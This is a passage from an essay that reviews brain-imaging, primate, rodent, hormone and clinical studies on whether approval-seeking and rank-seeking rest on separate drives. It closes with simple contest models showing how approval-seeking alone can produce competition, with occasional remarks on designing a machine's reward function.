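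That makes two entirely separate groups of neurons less likely, but it comes from a second analysis of the same 19 people. Two separate groups could also produce similar patterns if they were spread through the region in similar proportions. According to *A decade of decoding reward-related fMRI signals* (2018), researchers who use this method to study reward rarely discuss the assumptions behind it.

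People also seem to learn from smiles and from money in similar ways. In *Social and monetary reward learning engage overlapping neural substrates*, participants did two learning tasks that differed only in the reward. In one they saw smiling or angry faces, and in the other they gained or lost money. In both tasks, activity in the striatum tracked the prediction error, the difference between the reward received and the reward expected. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead, tracked how much participants valued an option when choosing it.

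The overlap doesn't appear in every experiment. In *Your smile won't affect me*, the ventral striatum (the lower part of the striatum) was active when people expected to see a happy face but not when they expected money, and the activity covered only five voxels (the small cubes that make up a brain scan). The money reward was a picture of a wallet with coins in it, which participants rated as less rewarding than the faces, so the choice of pictures may explain the difference.

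### Likes on social media

A "like" is a simple form of approval. *The Effects of Social Feedback Through the "Like" Feature on Brain Activity* (Dores, Peixoto and colleagues, 2025) reviewed about a dozen studies with a little over 500 participants in total. Positive feedback increased activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the amygdala and the nucleus accumbens, which is part of the ventral striatum. The nucleus accumbens responded more strongly in people who used social media more intensively. Feedback from someone the participant viewed favourably also produced more activity in the amygdala and ventromedial prefrontal cortex.

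Some of the studies found that the striatum responded to social feedback whether it was good or bad, so activity there may not always mean that someone is pleased. The studies also have statistical weaknesses. None reported a power calculation, which shows whether a sample is large enough to detect the effect, and most gave no clear reason for their sample size.

Likes also make it hard to study approval separately from comparison, because people can compare how many they get. Several studies compared brain activity when people received many likes and when they received few. Someone who gets 80 likes may be glad that 80 people enjoyed her photograph, or glad to have beaten her friends, who usually get 30. Brain regions that respond to a large number of likes could be responding to the approval or to the favorable comparison.

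### When someone else gets more

Fliessbach and colleagues (2007) tested comparison directly in *Social comparison affects reward-related brain activity in the human ventral striatum*. They put pairs of people in neighbouring scanners, paid them for correct answers in a simple dot-estimation task, and varied how much the other person earned. The main analysis covered 33 men. Activity in the ventral striatum depended on the partner's pay, and HealthDay's *Social Comparison Important in Brain's Reward Processing* reports that it was higher when participants earned more than their partner.

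This resembles the comparison term in the utility function, with money in place of approval. But a man who is paid less than his partner for the same correct answer also learns that the experimenters could have paid him more. He may be disappointed about the money he missed without caring that someone else has it.

Bault, Joffily and colleagues (2011) partly separated these reactions in *Medial prefrontal cortex and striatum mediate the influence of social comparison*. Participants chose between two lotteries. In the private condition they then saw what the other lottery would have paid, and in the social condition they saw the result of the lottery that another person had chosen. The striatum was more active when participants won more than the other person than when they won alone, and less active when they won less. Participants could also compare their result with another in the private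 condition, so missed opportunities are unlikely to explain the whole effect.

In *The envious brain*, Dvash and colleagues (2010) had participants play a game of chance for money. When participants lost but learned that someone else had lost more, activity in their ventral striatum could rise to about the same level as when they won.

But the striatum doesn't always respond to another person's gain as it would to a loss. According to the review *The role of the striatum in social behavior*, it becomes more active when people watch someone else succeed, and it is more active when they share a gain with a close friend than with a stranger. So how people respond to another's gain seems to depend on who the other person is and whether they are competing. Byrnes's friend–enemy parameter could account for part of this. But the strangers in the money experiments had done nothing to become enemies,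 so any effect of their pay more likely comes from people using others as a reference point.

None of these experiments shows whether participants would have paid to lower the other person's reward. A participant may feel a little better when he learns that he earned more than his partner, but still refuse to pay anything to stay ahead.

### Moving up or down a ranking

NIMH's *Human Brain Appears "Hard-Wired" for Hierarchy* (2008) describes a study of rank itself, in which Caroline Zink and colleagues (2008) had 72 participants play a computer game for money. Each participant received a rank that supposedly reflected their skill. They occasionally saw the picture and score of a better player and a worse player, who they thought were playing in other rooms. In fact, a computer simulated both players, and the researchers had fixed the results in advance. The participants knew that the others'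 scores could not affect their own winnings, and the researchers told them to ignore those scores.

The ventral striatum responded as much to a possible change in rank as to winning money. Since rank brought no money in the game, this suggests that people care about their position even when it has no practical use. But participants may have brought this habit from ordinary life, where rank is often useful. They may also have wanted to know how good they were at the game, which is Festinger's drive to evaluate oneself.

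The ventral striatum responded to a possible fall in rank as well as a possible rise. People who want high rank should not enjoy the prospect of losing it, so this activity can't simply be pleasure. NIMH says the ventral striatum signals how important an event is, which fits the result better. On that reading, though, the result shows only that rank matters to people, and rank would also matter to someone who merely hates being last.

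Watanabe and Yamamoto (2015), in *Neural mechanisms of social dominance*, report that the ventral striatum was more active for a superior player than an inferior one, even when participants knew the player was a computer. The amygdala, by contrast, responded more to superior players only when the ranking could change, and its response was related to how good participants felt after beating a superior.

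The happier participants felt at the top of a ranking that could change, the more active certain brain areas became when they saw a result that could lower their rank. NIMH describes these areas as circuitry for emotional pain. If that label is right, some people enjoy being above others and find it painful to drop below them, which would be hard to explain if they only wanted equality.

Zink's and Izuma's papers appeared in the same issue of the journal *Neuron*. Saxe and Haushofer (2008) wrote in *For Love or Money*, a commentary on both, that the striatum shows a common reward signal for money, praise and status. However, Izuma compared praise with money and Zink compared rank with money, in different people doing different tasks, and neither compared praise with rank. Praise and rank could each resemble money in striatal activity without using the same neurons there.

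### Agreement from a superior

In *Distinctive Roles of Medial Prefrontal Cortex Subregions in Strategic Conformity*, Kim, Kim and Kim (2023) studied rank together with something close to approval. They told 45 people that tests of time estimation and visual discrimination would decide their rank among three players, then ranked every participant second, between two imaginary partners. In the scanner, each participant said whether they liked or disliked each of 120 abstract images, saw one partner's opinion of it, and rated it again. For half the images, participants believed that both partners would see their final rating.

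The ventral striatum and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex were more active when the superior partner agreed with the participant than when the inferior one did. When the partner disagreed, these regions were less active for the superior partner than for the inferior one. Rank alone made no clear difference at that moment.

Byrnes's formula for approval, f · s · p, predicts this order. Suppose the participant sees both partners as friends (f = 1), the arousal s is 2 for the superior and 0.5 for the inferior, and p is 1 for agreement and −1 for disagreement. The rewards are then 2 and 0.5 for agreement, and −2 and −0.5 for disagreement. So a person can respond strongly to someone else's rank because that person's approval matters more, without wishing to outrank them. A brain response that depends on rank is therefore weak evidence of rank-seeking.

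The participants' choices also suggest that they wanted to make a good impression. After a disagreement with the superior, they switched to the superior's opinion 38 per cent of the time if the partners would see the answer and 17 per cent if it was private. With the inferior, the figures were 10 and 9 per cent. People who feared being judged badly were somewhat more likely to adapt their answers strategically (r = .25), while a liking for hierarchy between groups made no clear difference (r = .08). That favours approval over rank as the motive, but the first correlation only just reached significance, and only on a lenient one-tailed test.

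One result is harder to reconcile with the formula. In the 19 participants who adapted their answers most strategically, a nearby area, the rostromedial prefrontal cortex, was more active when the inferior partner disagreed with them than when that partner agreed. Perhaps these participants liked having different tastes from the inferior partner, which would be a form of comparison.

Agreement is also different from approval, because a partner who likes the same picture has expressed no opinion of the participant. Participants may have taken agreement from someone who scored high on a visual test as a sign that their own judgement was good.

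### Combining the studies

Yaple and Yu (2020), in *Upward and downward comparisons across monetary and status domains*, combined the results of 39 studies of money (1,231 participants) and 23 studies of status (572 participants). A downward comparison is with someone worse off, and an upward comparison is with someone better off. Downward comparisons of both money and status activated the right striatum. Upward comparisons of both activated an area in the middle of the frontal lobes that includes part of the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex. Upward comparisons of money also activated the insula, a fold of cortex that researchers often associate with losses.

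Yaple and Yu take this as partial support for a "common currency", the idea that the brain puts different rewards on a single scale. The brain would then treat being ahead of someone like a gain and being behind like a loss. Yaple and Yu separated money from status because an earlier meta-analysis by Luo and colleagues had pooled them. When people compare amounts of money, it is hard to tell whether the brain is responding to the comparison or to the money.

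The money studies still have that problem. Twenty-two of the 39 used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, both get nothing. A low offer gives the second player less than the proposer, but it also gives him less money than a fair offer would.

The status studies avoid this problem, but their result is much weaker. The shared area in the right striatum was only 22 cubes, each 2 mm wide, which is smaller than a pea. The corresponding area for money alone was 714 cubes. When Yaple and Yu repeated the analysis, leaving out a different study each time, the shared area disappeared in about one repeat in six.

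One of the status studies is about praise. In *Nucleus accumbens response to gains in reputation for the self*, Meshi, Morawetz and Heekeren (2013) showed 31 people words that others had supposedly used to describe them. The difference between each participant's nucleus accumbens response to praise for themselves and to praise for someone else predicted how much they used social media. Yaple and Yu count this as a downward comparison, but Ben may respond more to compliments about himself than to compliments about Ana just because they are about him. If a meta-analysis counts that as comparison, some of the overlap it finds between approval and comparison comes from how the researchers sorted the studies.

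*Increased default mode network activation in depression and social anxiety* gives a cleaner contrast because it holds the participant's own result fixed. When participants were right, the caudate nucleus, the anterior insula and several frontal areas were more active if the other person was wrong than if both were right. When participants were wrong, the anterior insula was more active if the other person was right than if both were wrong. Since the anterior insula responded both to being ahead and to being behind, its activity is poor evidence that a comparison felt like a loss.

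### Inferring a motive from an active region

Most of these interpretations infer a feeling from activity in a brain region. Kim and Sul (2023) acknowledge this in *On the relationship between the social brain, social connectedness, and wellbeing*, explaining that researchers call social acceptance rewarding because they assume that whatever activates the reward regions is rewarding, or that the brain at least treats it as rewarding. The neuroscientist Russell Poldrack called this kind of reasoning reverse inference and warned that it fails when a region is active in many situations.

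Activity in the ventral striatum is strong evidence that someone enjoys outranking others only if the region is usually inactive when that enjoyment is absent. In a made-up example, the region is active in 80 per cent of the cases in which people enjoy outranking someone, and in 60 per cent of otherwise similar cases in which they don't. A researcher who starts out thinking that the two kinds of case are equally likely, and then sees activity in the region, should raise the probability of enjoyment from 50 per cent to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.6), or about 57 per cent. If the region were active in only 5 per cent of the other cases, the probability would rise to 94 per cent.

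In *Prestige, Pride, and Belief*, Niazi (2026) lists food, money, social rewards and humour among the things the ventral striatum responds to. He concludes that its prediction errors are largely domain-general, meaning that they are much the same whatever the reward is, and argues that this makes it harder to infer a process specific to status. Niazi is a pharmaceutical scientist who describes himself as an outsider to the field, but the experiments on money and praise support his view.

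Social rejection and physical pain activate overlapping brain regions, but their patterns of activity can be told apart. In early scans, people left out of a ball-tossing game by other players showed activity in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex and the anterior insula, which also respond to physical pain. Many researchers concluded from this overlap that rejection literally hurts. Niazi describes how Woo and colleagues later used pattern analysis to separate the two. A program trained to recognise physical pain did no better than chance at recognising rejection, and one trained to recognise rejection did no better than chance at recognising physical pain.

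The original finding has also proved less reliable than it seemed. In Kim and Sul's meta-analysis of 53 studies of the ball-tossing game, with 1,817 participants, fewer than 15 per cent of the studies found activity in the dorsal anterior cingulate. Many experiments on praise and rank are no larger than the early ones on rejection. No pattern analysis has yet compared praise with rank.

### One reward response with several inputs

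The striatum may also be the wrong place to look for separate drives. In Byrnes's two-part model, it belongs to the part that learns, which has to respond to every reward, whichever innate drive produced it. So it would respond to both praise and rank whether one drive rewarded both, two drives rewarded them separately, or people had learned to value rank without an innate drive for it.

Scans of the hypothalamus, where Byrnes places the drives, might be more informative, but the hypothalamus is only about the size of an almond, and the groups of cells he proposes would be very close together. Kim and colleagues, for example, scanned the brain in cubes 3 mm wide and then blurred the images with an 8 mm filter, a common way to reduce noise. The resulting images are too coarse to separate neighbouring groups of cells. Researchers can separate them much better in animals.

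Scans have been better at showing how the brain keeps track of rank. In an experiment by Kumaran and colleagues that Watanabe and Yamamoto describe, participants learned the ranks of people in a group and of galaxies ordered by their mineral content. The more confident participants were about the people's ranks, the more active their amygdala and the front of their hippocampus were, but this was not true for galaxies. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex took part in learning both kinds of ranking, according to *The Neural Circuit Architecture of Social Hierarchy in Rodents and Primates*. In a later study that Niazi cites, part of the medial prefrontal cortex was active when people updated what they knew about the ranking in their own group, but not in another person's.

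So the brain seems to get information about rank partly from areas that it does not use for every kind of reward. But knowing one's rank is different from wanting a higher one. Ben needs to know that his manager outranks him to see why her good opinion matters to his career, and he could use that knowledge without wanting her job.

In *The neurobiology of rewards and values in social decision making*, Ruff and Fehr describe two competing accounts of how the brain values social and non-social things. The accounts differ in how they combine a common currency with processing specific to social life. The experiments on praise and money support some kind of common currency, but they don't settle whether approval and rank feed into it through separate drives, because an approval circuit that accounts for the other person's importance would also need information about rank.

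### The experiment that is missing

To separate the two wishes with brain imaging, researchers would have to vary how much praise a participant gets and, independently, how much someone else gets. None of the experiments described here does this with praise. Fliessbach and colleagues came close, but with money. Meshi and colleagues measured participants' responses to praise for themselves and for others, but not how praise for someone else changes the response to their own.

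Suppose Ben and Ana each receive either warm praise, scored as 1, or lukewarm praise, scored as 0. The table shows how rewarding each combination should be for Ben if he has only one of the two wishes.

| Praise for Ben | Praise for Ana | If Ben wants only approval | If Ben wants only to be ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | Lukewarm | 1 | 1 |
| Warm | Warm | 1 | 0 |
| Lukewarm | Lukewarm | 0 | 0 |
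| Lukewarm | Warm | 0 | −1 |

The two middle rows are the most useful because Ben and Ana get equal praise in both. If Ben's reward regions respond more when both get warm praise than they do in the other middle row, he values approval itself. If praise for Ana also weakens his response to his own praise, he is comparing himself with her as well. To avoid the problems in Anderson and Hildreth's experiment, Ben would have to read specific comments before seeing Ana's, with no prize at stake.

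Niazi proposes a different test that would compare rank people win in contests (dominance) with rank others freely grant them for their skill (prestige). He points out that no scanning experiment has yet separated prestige from rank in general. His test could show whether the brain distinguishes prestige from dominance, but both conditions involve a ranking, so it would not show whether people can enjoy admiration without being ranked.

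Even a clear result from Ben and Ana's experiment would not settle how many drives there are, since a single region could add up rewards from two sources. Researchers could also test whether the two effects vary independently from person to person. If many people responded strongly to their own praise and not at all to Ana's, a designer would have some reason to think that the first wish can exist without the second. This test would need a large sample, because differences between people are harder to measure reliably than an average. Niazi notes that studies in this field often have only 15 to 30 participants.

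## What animal circuits, hormones and clinical cases show

Brain scans only record activity, but in animals researchers can switch a chosen group of neurons on or off and see which behaviour changes. If the wish for approval and the wish to outrank others have separate mechanisms, it should be possible to change either wish without changing the other.

However, animals can't show this for approval in the human sense. The experiments are about rank and affiliation (seeking and keeping company), and affiliation is at most one part of the wish for approval. A mouse may seek company, and a monkey may groom a companion, without caring what the other animal thinks of it.

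Suppose a drug stops a monkey from challenging its rivals but not from grooming its friends. The two behaviors may depend on different mechanisms, or the drug may have made the monkey tired and grooming may take less effort. Researchers therefore look for a double dissociation, which also requires another intervention that reduces grooming but not challenges, because tiredness can't explain both results.

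### Single cells in monkeys

An electrode can record one neuron at a time, which a brain scan cannot do. Klein and Platt (2013), in *Social Information Signaling by Neurons in Primate Striatum*, let two male macaques choose between juice alone and juice followed by a picture. The picture was the face of a dominant or a subordinate male they knew, the hindquarters of a female they knew, or a grey square.

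Of the 151 neurons recorded in the striatum, 36 per cent responded differently depending on the picture and 30 per cent depending on the juice, but only 6 per cent did both. If the two kinds of response were unrelated, about 11 per cent of the cells should have shown both (0.36 × 0.30). The two groups therefore overlapped little, although a brain scan could easily have shown a single region responding to both.

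*Dynamic influences on the neural encoding of social valence* (Padilla-Coreano, Tye and Zelikowsky, 2022) describes cells in the ventral striatum that distinguish dominant from subordinate faces and mostly don't respond to a drink. Klein and Platt's count of social cells supports a weaker claim, because a cell that only distinguished a female from a grey square also counted as social. They also recorded few cells from the ventral striatum of one monkey. The cells' firing did not follow how much the monkeys wanted to see each picture, so it may have represented what the picture showed rather than its value to the monkey.

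The amygdala seems to work differently. Padilla-Coreano and colleagues report that amygdala cells that respond to rewards also carry information about other monkeys' rank. The Transmitter's *Monkeys’ amygdala cells adapt to social status* describes a more recent experiment in which two macaques watched videos of four unfamiliar monkeys, whose hierarchy the researchers had made up. Nearly a quarter of the amygdala cells fired differently for the dominant and the subordinate animal in a scene. The viewers had no place in this hierarchy, so the cells could not have been responding to any gain or loss for the viewers themselves.

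A monkey can lose its rank after damage to the amygdala. Watanabe and Yamamoto describe an early study in which high-ranking monkeys became extremely submissive after such damage. In later studies, monkeys with amygdala damage no longer responded properly to threats. A monkey could therefore lose rank because it misreads threats, even if it still wants to keep its rank.

### When another monkey gets the water

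The animal experiments closest to the case of Ana and Ben use water in place of praise. In *Social reward monitoring and valuation in the macaque brain*, Noritake, Ninomiya and Isoda (2018) showed pairs of monkeys pictures that predicted how likely each was to get water. Monkeys lick their lips in anticipation of a reward, and lick more when they value it more. They licked less when their partner was more likely to get water, even though their own chance was unchanged. According to the National Institute for Physiological Sciences' *Neuroscience of Envy* (2018), this effect disappeared when the water went into a bucket, or when the partner was present but received none.

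Neurons in the medial prefrontal cortex tracked the two monkeys' rewards separately, and dopamine neurons in the midbrain combined them into one value, as expected if one monkey's reward is a reference point for valuing the other's. But dopamine neurons also respond to learned predictions, and a monkey may have learned that when a companion eats, less is left. The recordings therefore don't show that the comparison is innate.

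In *Chemogenetic dissection of a prefrontal-hypothalamic circuit for socially subjective reward valuation*, Noritake, Ninomiya and colleagues (2023) then interrupted signals from the prefrontal cortex to the lateral hypothalamus, an area involved in reward. They used two viruses to put an artificial receptor into only those prefrontal neurons that connect to the lateral hypothalamus, so that a drug acting on the receptor could silence them. In some trials the monkey's own chance of water varied from picture to picture, and in others its partner's chance did. The table shows the correlation between each chance and how much the monkey licked.

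| | Own chance, no drug | Own chance, drug | Partner's chance, no drug | Partner's chance, drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monkey P | 0.10 | 0.11 | −0.09 | 0.02 |
| Monkey A | 0.12 | 0.13 | −0.05 | −0.03 |

The correlations are small, but they fit the pattern a designer would hope for. The drug weakened the effect of the partner's water but not the effect of the monkey's own water, which corresponds to lowering b in the earlier utility function without lowering a.

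The opposite result is missing, since the same team's earlier silencing of neurons in the lateral hypothalamus itself made the monkeys less sensitive to both rewards. It is also unclear whether the drug removed envy or only the information that envy depends on. A monkey that doesn't register its partner's water can neither resent it nor be pleased for the partner. Programmers who copied this by hiding other people's results from a machine might remove its sympathy along with its rivalry.

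The experimenters also never gave both monkeys water in the same trial, to mimic scarcity in the wild. Whenever the partner got water, the other monkey got none, and it might have come to dislike the partner's water for that reason. The bucket result counts against this explanation, provided the same rule applied to the bucket.

Other cells respond to inequality itself. Báez-Mendoza, van Coeverden and Schultz (2015), in *A neuronal reward inequity signal in primate striatum*, recorded from monkeys that sat opposite each other and received equal or unequal rewards. Some striatal neurons had distinct signals for getting less than the partner and for getting more, and not all of these neurons tracked the monkey's own reward. This fits the idea that disliking being behind and enjoying being ahead are different, though a signal of being ahead is not necessarily pleasant.

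### Moving mice up the ranks

Researchers usually measure rank in mice with the tube test. Two mice enter a narrow tube from opposite ends, and the one that forces the other to back out wins. *History of winning remodels thalamo-PFC circuit to reinforce social dominance* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2017) reports that neurons in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex fire when a mouse makes an effort in the tube. Activating this area made mice win at once, and inhibiting it made them lose. Strengthening or weakening its input from the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, changed their rank for longer. The same circuit also helped mice that had won one kind of contest win another kind.

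This effect seems solid. In *Regulation of social interaction in mice by a frontostriatal circuit*, Fetcho, Hall and colleagues (2023) activated the same area and also saw more pushing, and low-ranking mice tended to rise in rank. The review *Mesocorticolimbic circuit mechanisms of social dominance behavior* describes experiments in which strengthening connections between neurons in the medial prefrontal cortex raised the rank of low-ranking mice, and weakening those connections lowered the rank of dominant mice.

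But a mouse can rise in rank without wanting rank more. It may just push harder or give up later. In *Glutamatergic projections from the substantia nigra pars reticulata to the dorsal raphe*, stimulating neurons in the substantia nigra, an area better known for its role in movement, also raised mice in the tube-test ranking. To separate a desire for rank from persistence, researchers would have to test whether the same stimulation makes a mouse push harder against an object blocking its way.

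Kay Tye and colleagues had mice compete with their cage-mates for a reward. They stimulated the mouse version of the pathway that Noritake and colleagues silenced in monkeys. According to Noritake and colleagues, the stimulated mice won more rewards, spent more time where the reward arrived, and were harder to displace. Tye's team thinks the pathway carries information about rank, while Noritake's thinks it carries information about the rewards others are about to get. Both may be right, since a dominant animal usually eats first. Neither experiment tested whether the animals still sought each other's company.

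### The need for company

The need for company seems to have its own circuits. In *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025) found two connected groups of neurons in the preoptic part of the mouse hypothalamus. One group is active while a mouse is alone and drives it to seek company. The other becomes active when the mouse rejoins others and makes the need subside, much as eating ends hunger.

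This gives some support to Byrnes's general view, because it shows that hardwired cells can produce a social drive, and those cells are close to where he guesses his "thinking of a conspecific" flag might be. However, the mice needed touch to satisfy the drive, and an animal satisfied by touch doesn't need to know whether the other animal is pleased with it. Programmers who copied this circuit would get a machine that dislikes being alone, but the circuit wouldn't make it take pride in honest work.

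The need for company and rank also affect each other. After a day alone, mice usually seek more contact, but Padilla-Coreano and colleagues report that low-ranking mice do so less, and that the dopamine neurons involved are less active in them. Perhaps company is worth less to an animal that others push around. If so, the two motives could still come from separate circuits. Most experiments on sociability can't show how rank affects it, because researchers introduced a mouse to a stranger without considering rank.

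### Testing both in the same animals

Two experiments measured something like both motives after changing a single pathway, and they point in different directions.

Fetcho and colleagues studied neurons that run from the ventromedial prefrontal cortex to the nucleus accumbens. When they silenced these neurons in low-ranking mice, the mice pushed less against dominant cage-mates but won no less often. Dominant mice pushed as much as before. The same pathway was also necessary for mice to approach others after repeated defeats. Silencing it therefore reduced both challenges to superiors and friendly approaches.

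That counts against a clean separation, but pushing a stronger mouse and approaching a stranger after repeated beatings both take some courage. The pathway may help a mouse overcome its fear, whatever its goal. This would explain why silencing the pathway made no difference to dominant mice, which had less to fear. It would also fit the finding that artificially activating the pathway did not increase pushing.

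The other experiment comes closest to showing half of a double dissociation. Ninomiya, Kaneko and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the neural circuit mechanisms of spontaneous social behavior in macaques*, let two pairs of male macaques move freely in a large cage for two to three hours at a time while software classified their behaviour. They silenced the pathway from the amygdala to the nucleus accumbens in the dominant member of each pair. These monkeys then mounted their partners less, which macaques often do to assert dominance. Grooming, which maintains bonds, and fighting did not clearly change.

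With only two pairs, a moderate change in grooming could have gone unnoticed, and in one pair the result was close to the usual cut-off (p = .069). Mounting is also an ambiguous measure of rank-seeking, because macaques sometimes mount each other to defuse tension or signal submission. A dominant monkey that mounts less may be less interested in dominance or just more relaxed. The case for two mechanisms would be much stronger if another intervention reduced grooming and left mounting unchanged, but Ninomiya and colleagues didn't find one. They did try oxytocin, a hormone that researchers often associate with bonding, and it increased mounting by the dominant monkeys, whichever member of the pair had inhaled it.

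### Testosterone and oxytocin in people

Hormones act on many parts of the brain at once, so they can't show where a motive comes from. But researchers can give them to people, who do care about approval.

Testosterone seems to make men more interested in status. Nave, Nadler and colleagues (2018), in *Single-dose testosterone administration increases men's preference for status goods*, gave 243 men either testosterone or a placebo. The testosterone group more strongly preferred prestigious brands to others of similar quality. They also liked a product more than the placebo group did when its description stressed status, but not when it stressed power or quality.

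Testosterone may also make men care less about an audience. In *Testosterone eliminates strategic prosocial behavior*, Kutlikova, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had 192 men do a learning task in which some choices benefited themselves and some benefited another person. Men given a placebo did more for others when somebody was watching, but men given testosterone did not.

These results fit the idea of separate motives, with testosterone strengthening the wish for rank and weakening the wish for approval, but they could have other explanations. An expensive watch brings its owner status only if other people are impressed by it, so the men in the first trial apparently still cared what others thought. Perhaps testosterone makes men want to be admired for being impressive instead of for being nice, or perhaps it makes them less willing to do what an audience expects. The two trials also tested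 different men, and neither measured whether they would pay to lower somebody else's standing.

Findings on hormones also have a poor record of replication. A small study of 16 women had suggested that testosterone makes people worse at reading feelings from a person's eyes, which Byrnes's approval circuit would need to do. Nadler, Camerer and colleagues (2019) found no such effect in two trials with 643 men in total, which they report in *Does testosterone impair men's cognitive empathy?*

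The evidence on oxytocin is no better. In *Intranasal administration of oxytocin increases envy and schadenfreude*, Shamay-Tsoory, Fischer and colleagues (2009) had 56 people play a game of chance against a fictitious opponent. Oxytocin made them more envious when the opponent won more than they did, and made them gloat more when they came out ahead. If oxytocin strengthens social reactions in general, it would affect friendly and competitive feelings alike, which would make it a poor tool for separating them. The result also comes from one small study, in a field whose best-known finding did not hold up. Declerck, Boone and colleagues (2020) tested 677 people for *A registered replication study on oxytocin and trust* and found no overall effect of oxytocin on trust.

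### Psychopathy

Byrnes's evidence for separate drives comes from people he calls sociopaths. He thinks Approval Reward and Sympathy Reward are very weak in at least one typical kind of sociopath, who therefore cares little about prestige except as a means to something else. Yet some of these people eagerly pursue dominance, so their desire for it presumably comes from something other than Approval Reward. Byrnes attributes it to a drive to feel feared.

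Psychologists, who usually use the term psychopathy, have findings that partly support Byrnes. In *Inverted Social Reward* (2014), Foulkes, McCrory and colleagues asked people what they enjoy about dealing with others. Those with more psychopathic traits reported that they enjoyed being cruel more and being kind less. But someone can enjoy cruelty because he likes to see people suffer, without caring whether they submit to him. In Byrnes's scheme that would be Schadenfreude Reward or Provocation Reward, not the drive to feel feared.

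Other findings are harder to square with his account. Marsh and Blair (2008) combined earlier studies in *Deficits in facial affect recognition among antisocial populations* and found that antisocial people are unusually bad at recognising fear in faces. A circuit that rewards a person for causing fear should work badly in someone who has trouble seeing it. But antisocial people may be able to rely on other signs of fear, such as a victim backing away or handing over his wallet.

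Byrnes's explanation of sociopathy also causes a problem for his argument. He attributes sociopathy to chronically low arousal, which would make other people's approval nearly unrewarding to a sociopath. But the reward for being feared also depends on arousal, so it should be weak too. To explain a sociopath who cares about dominance but not approval, Byrnes would have to add an assumption, for example that threatening people raises a sociopath's arousal and chatting with them doesn't.

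Psychopaths may not be indifferent to admiration, either. Robert Hare's checklist, the standard clinical one, includes superficial charm and a grandiose sense of self-worth. A psychopath may use charm only to get money out of people, but if he has a grandiose view of himself, he may well want others to share it. If he does, the wish for admiration and the wish for dominance have both survived, and what he lacks is concern for other people.

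### Reputation in autism

Autism offers a more controlled test of whether people care about their reputation. In *Insensitivity to social reputation in autism*, Izuma, Matsumoto and colleagues (2011) asked autistic and non-autistic adults to make real donations to charity, sometimes alone and sometimes in front of an observer. The non-autistic adults gave more when watched, but the autistic adults gave the same either way. Both groups did better on an attention test when watched, so the autistic adults had noticed the observer and reacted.

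But they may still have wanted approval. Giving more to improve one's reputation requires considering what the observer is thinking and expecting generosity to impress them. Someone who wants approval but doesn't make that inference will behave like someone who doesn't care about it. Many autistic adults say they work hard to hide their autistic traits in order to fit in, which suggests that they care what other people think.

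Perceiving rank can likewise be separate from wanting it. Watanabe and Yamamoto mention that people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex become less sensitive to some signs of dominance. Such a patient might fail to defer to his boss because he hasn't noticed that she is annoyed, rather than because he wants to outrank her.

Izuma and colleagues did not measure how much their participants wanted to outrank others. Even if autistic people compete for rank as much as anyone else, they would be another example of rank-seeking without much approval-seeking, like the sociopaths in Byrnes's account. A designer needs evidence of the reverse, from people who care a great deal about what others think of them but would give up nothing to outrank them. Clinicians are unlikely to see such people, because a lack of interest in rank is not something people seek treatment for.

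## How approval-seeking alone can become competition

Suppose Ana is the kind of person a designer would like to copy. She wants approval, but her utility function has no term that compares her with others. She may still compete with Ben if there isn't enough approval for both of them. Such approval is rival, meaning one person can gain it only if another loses it, as when there is one prize or limited attention.

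### A contest for attention

Ana and Ben post on a company forum, where their colleagues spend a fixed amount of time T reading each week. Every author gets a share of that time in proportion to the effort they put in. To keep the sums simple, one unit of effort costs as much as one unit of attention is worth. If Ana's effort is e and everyone's effort, including hers, adds up to S, she ends up with

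T·e/S − e

A little more effort brings her attention at a rate of T·(S − e)/S² per unit. She keeps adding effort until that rate falls to 1, which is what a unit costs. If all n authors are in the same position, they choose the same e, and S is n times e. Solving for e gives

e = T(n − 1)/n²

With T = 100, two authors spend 25 each, or 50 in total, while ten authors spend 9 each, or 90 in total. Readers may get better posts, but they still hand out exactly 100 units of attention, so the authors as a group gain nothing from working harder. If two authors agreed to make only a token effort, they would keep nearly all of the 100 between them.

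Economists call this a Tullock contest. *Entry Barriers in Content Markets* (2025) points out that an online platform creates one when it rewards creators in proportion to the quality of their work. When costs are constant, contestants use up the same fraction of the prize, (n − 1)/n, however big it is. But in a model with rising costs in *Success functions in large contests* (2024), they use up a larger fraction of a bigger prize, and can even spend more than it is worth.

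How much effort contestants put in also depends on how strongly the audience favours the best work. According to *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021), if each person's share of attention is proportional to the square of their effort, the contestants' combined effort is worth as much as the prize. They use up a little less in a contest fought over several rounds, such as a best of three. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) proves for a broad class of these contests that total effort stays below the value of the prize.

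Now suppose that colleagues have time for every post, and each author earns approval of 10√e whatever the others do. The table compares the two situations.

| | Two people, rival | Ten people, rival | Any number, non-rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort per person | 25 | 9 | 25 |
| Approval per person | 50 | 10 | 50 |
| Approval minus effort | 25 | 1 | 25 |
| Ben's gain if Ana makes one unit less effort | about 1 | about 0.1 | 0 |

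With two people, Ana and Ben each work as hard and get as much approval in one situation as in the other, so you couldn't tell from their effort which one they were in. But when approval is rival, Ben gains if Ana does less, so he has a reason to keep her busy with something else. The earlier test for a comparison term therefore has to hold Ben's own approval fixed.

Limited attention doesn't always make people work harder. *An attention economy model of co-evolution between content quality and audience selectivity* (2026) describes viewers who can take in only a fraction of what providers produce, and providers who choose between high and low effort. Nobody in this model cares about rank either. Whatever the other settings, one stable outcome is that providers make low-effort content and viewers watch it passively.

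### Judges who grade against the average

One person's gain in approval can also reduce another's, even when the judge has time for everyone. *The Economy of Esteem* (Brennan and Pettit, 2004) argues that we esteem people partly for how well they do compared with others, so a performance that once impressed us stops doing so when everyone can match it.

A simple version of such a judge is a manager whose approval of Ben is

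r_i = q_i − k·Q_i

where q_i is the quality of his report, Q_i is the average quality of the others' reports, and k is how far she grades against the average. If k is 0, everyone can earn her approval independently. If k is 1, the approval she gives out always sums to zero, and when everyone's reports improve by the same amount nobody is any better off.

Ben may want only the manager's approval, but her approval of him falls when Ana's report gets better, so he has the same reason to hold Ana back as someone who wants to outrank her. The comparison is in the manager's formula, not Ben's. Removing a comparison term from a machine's reward function would therefore not change how it behaves in front of a judge like this manager.

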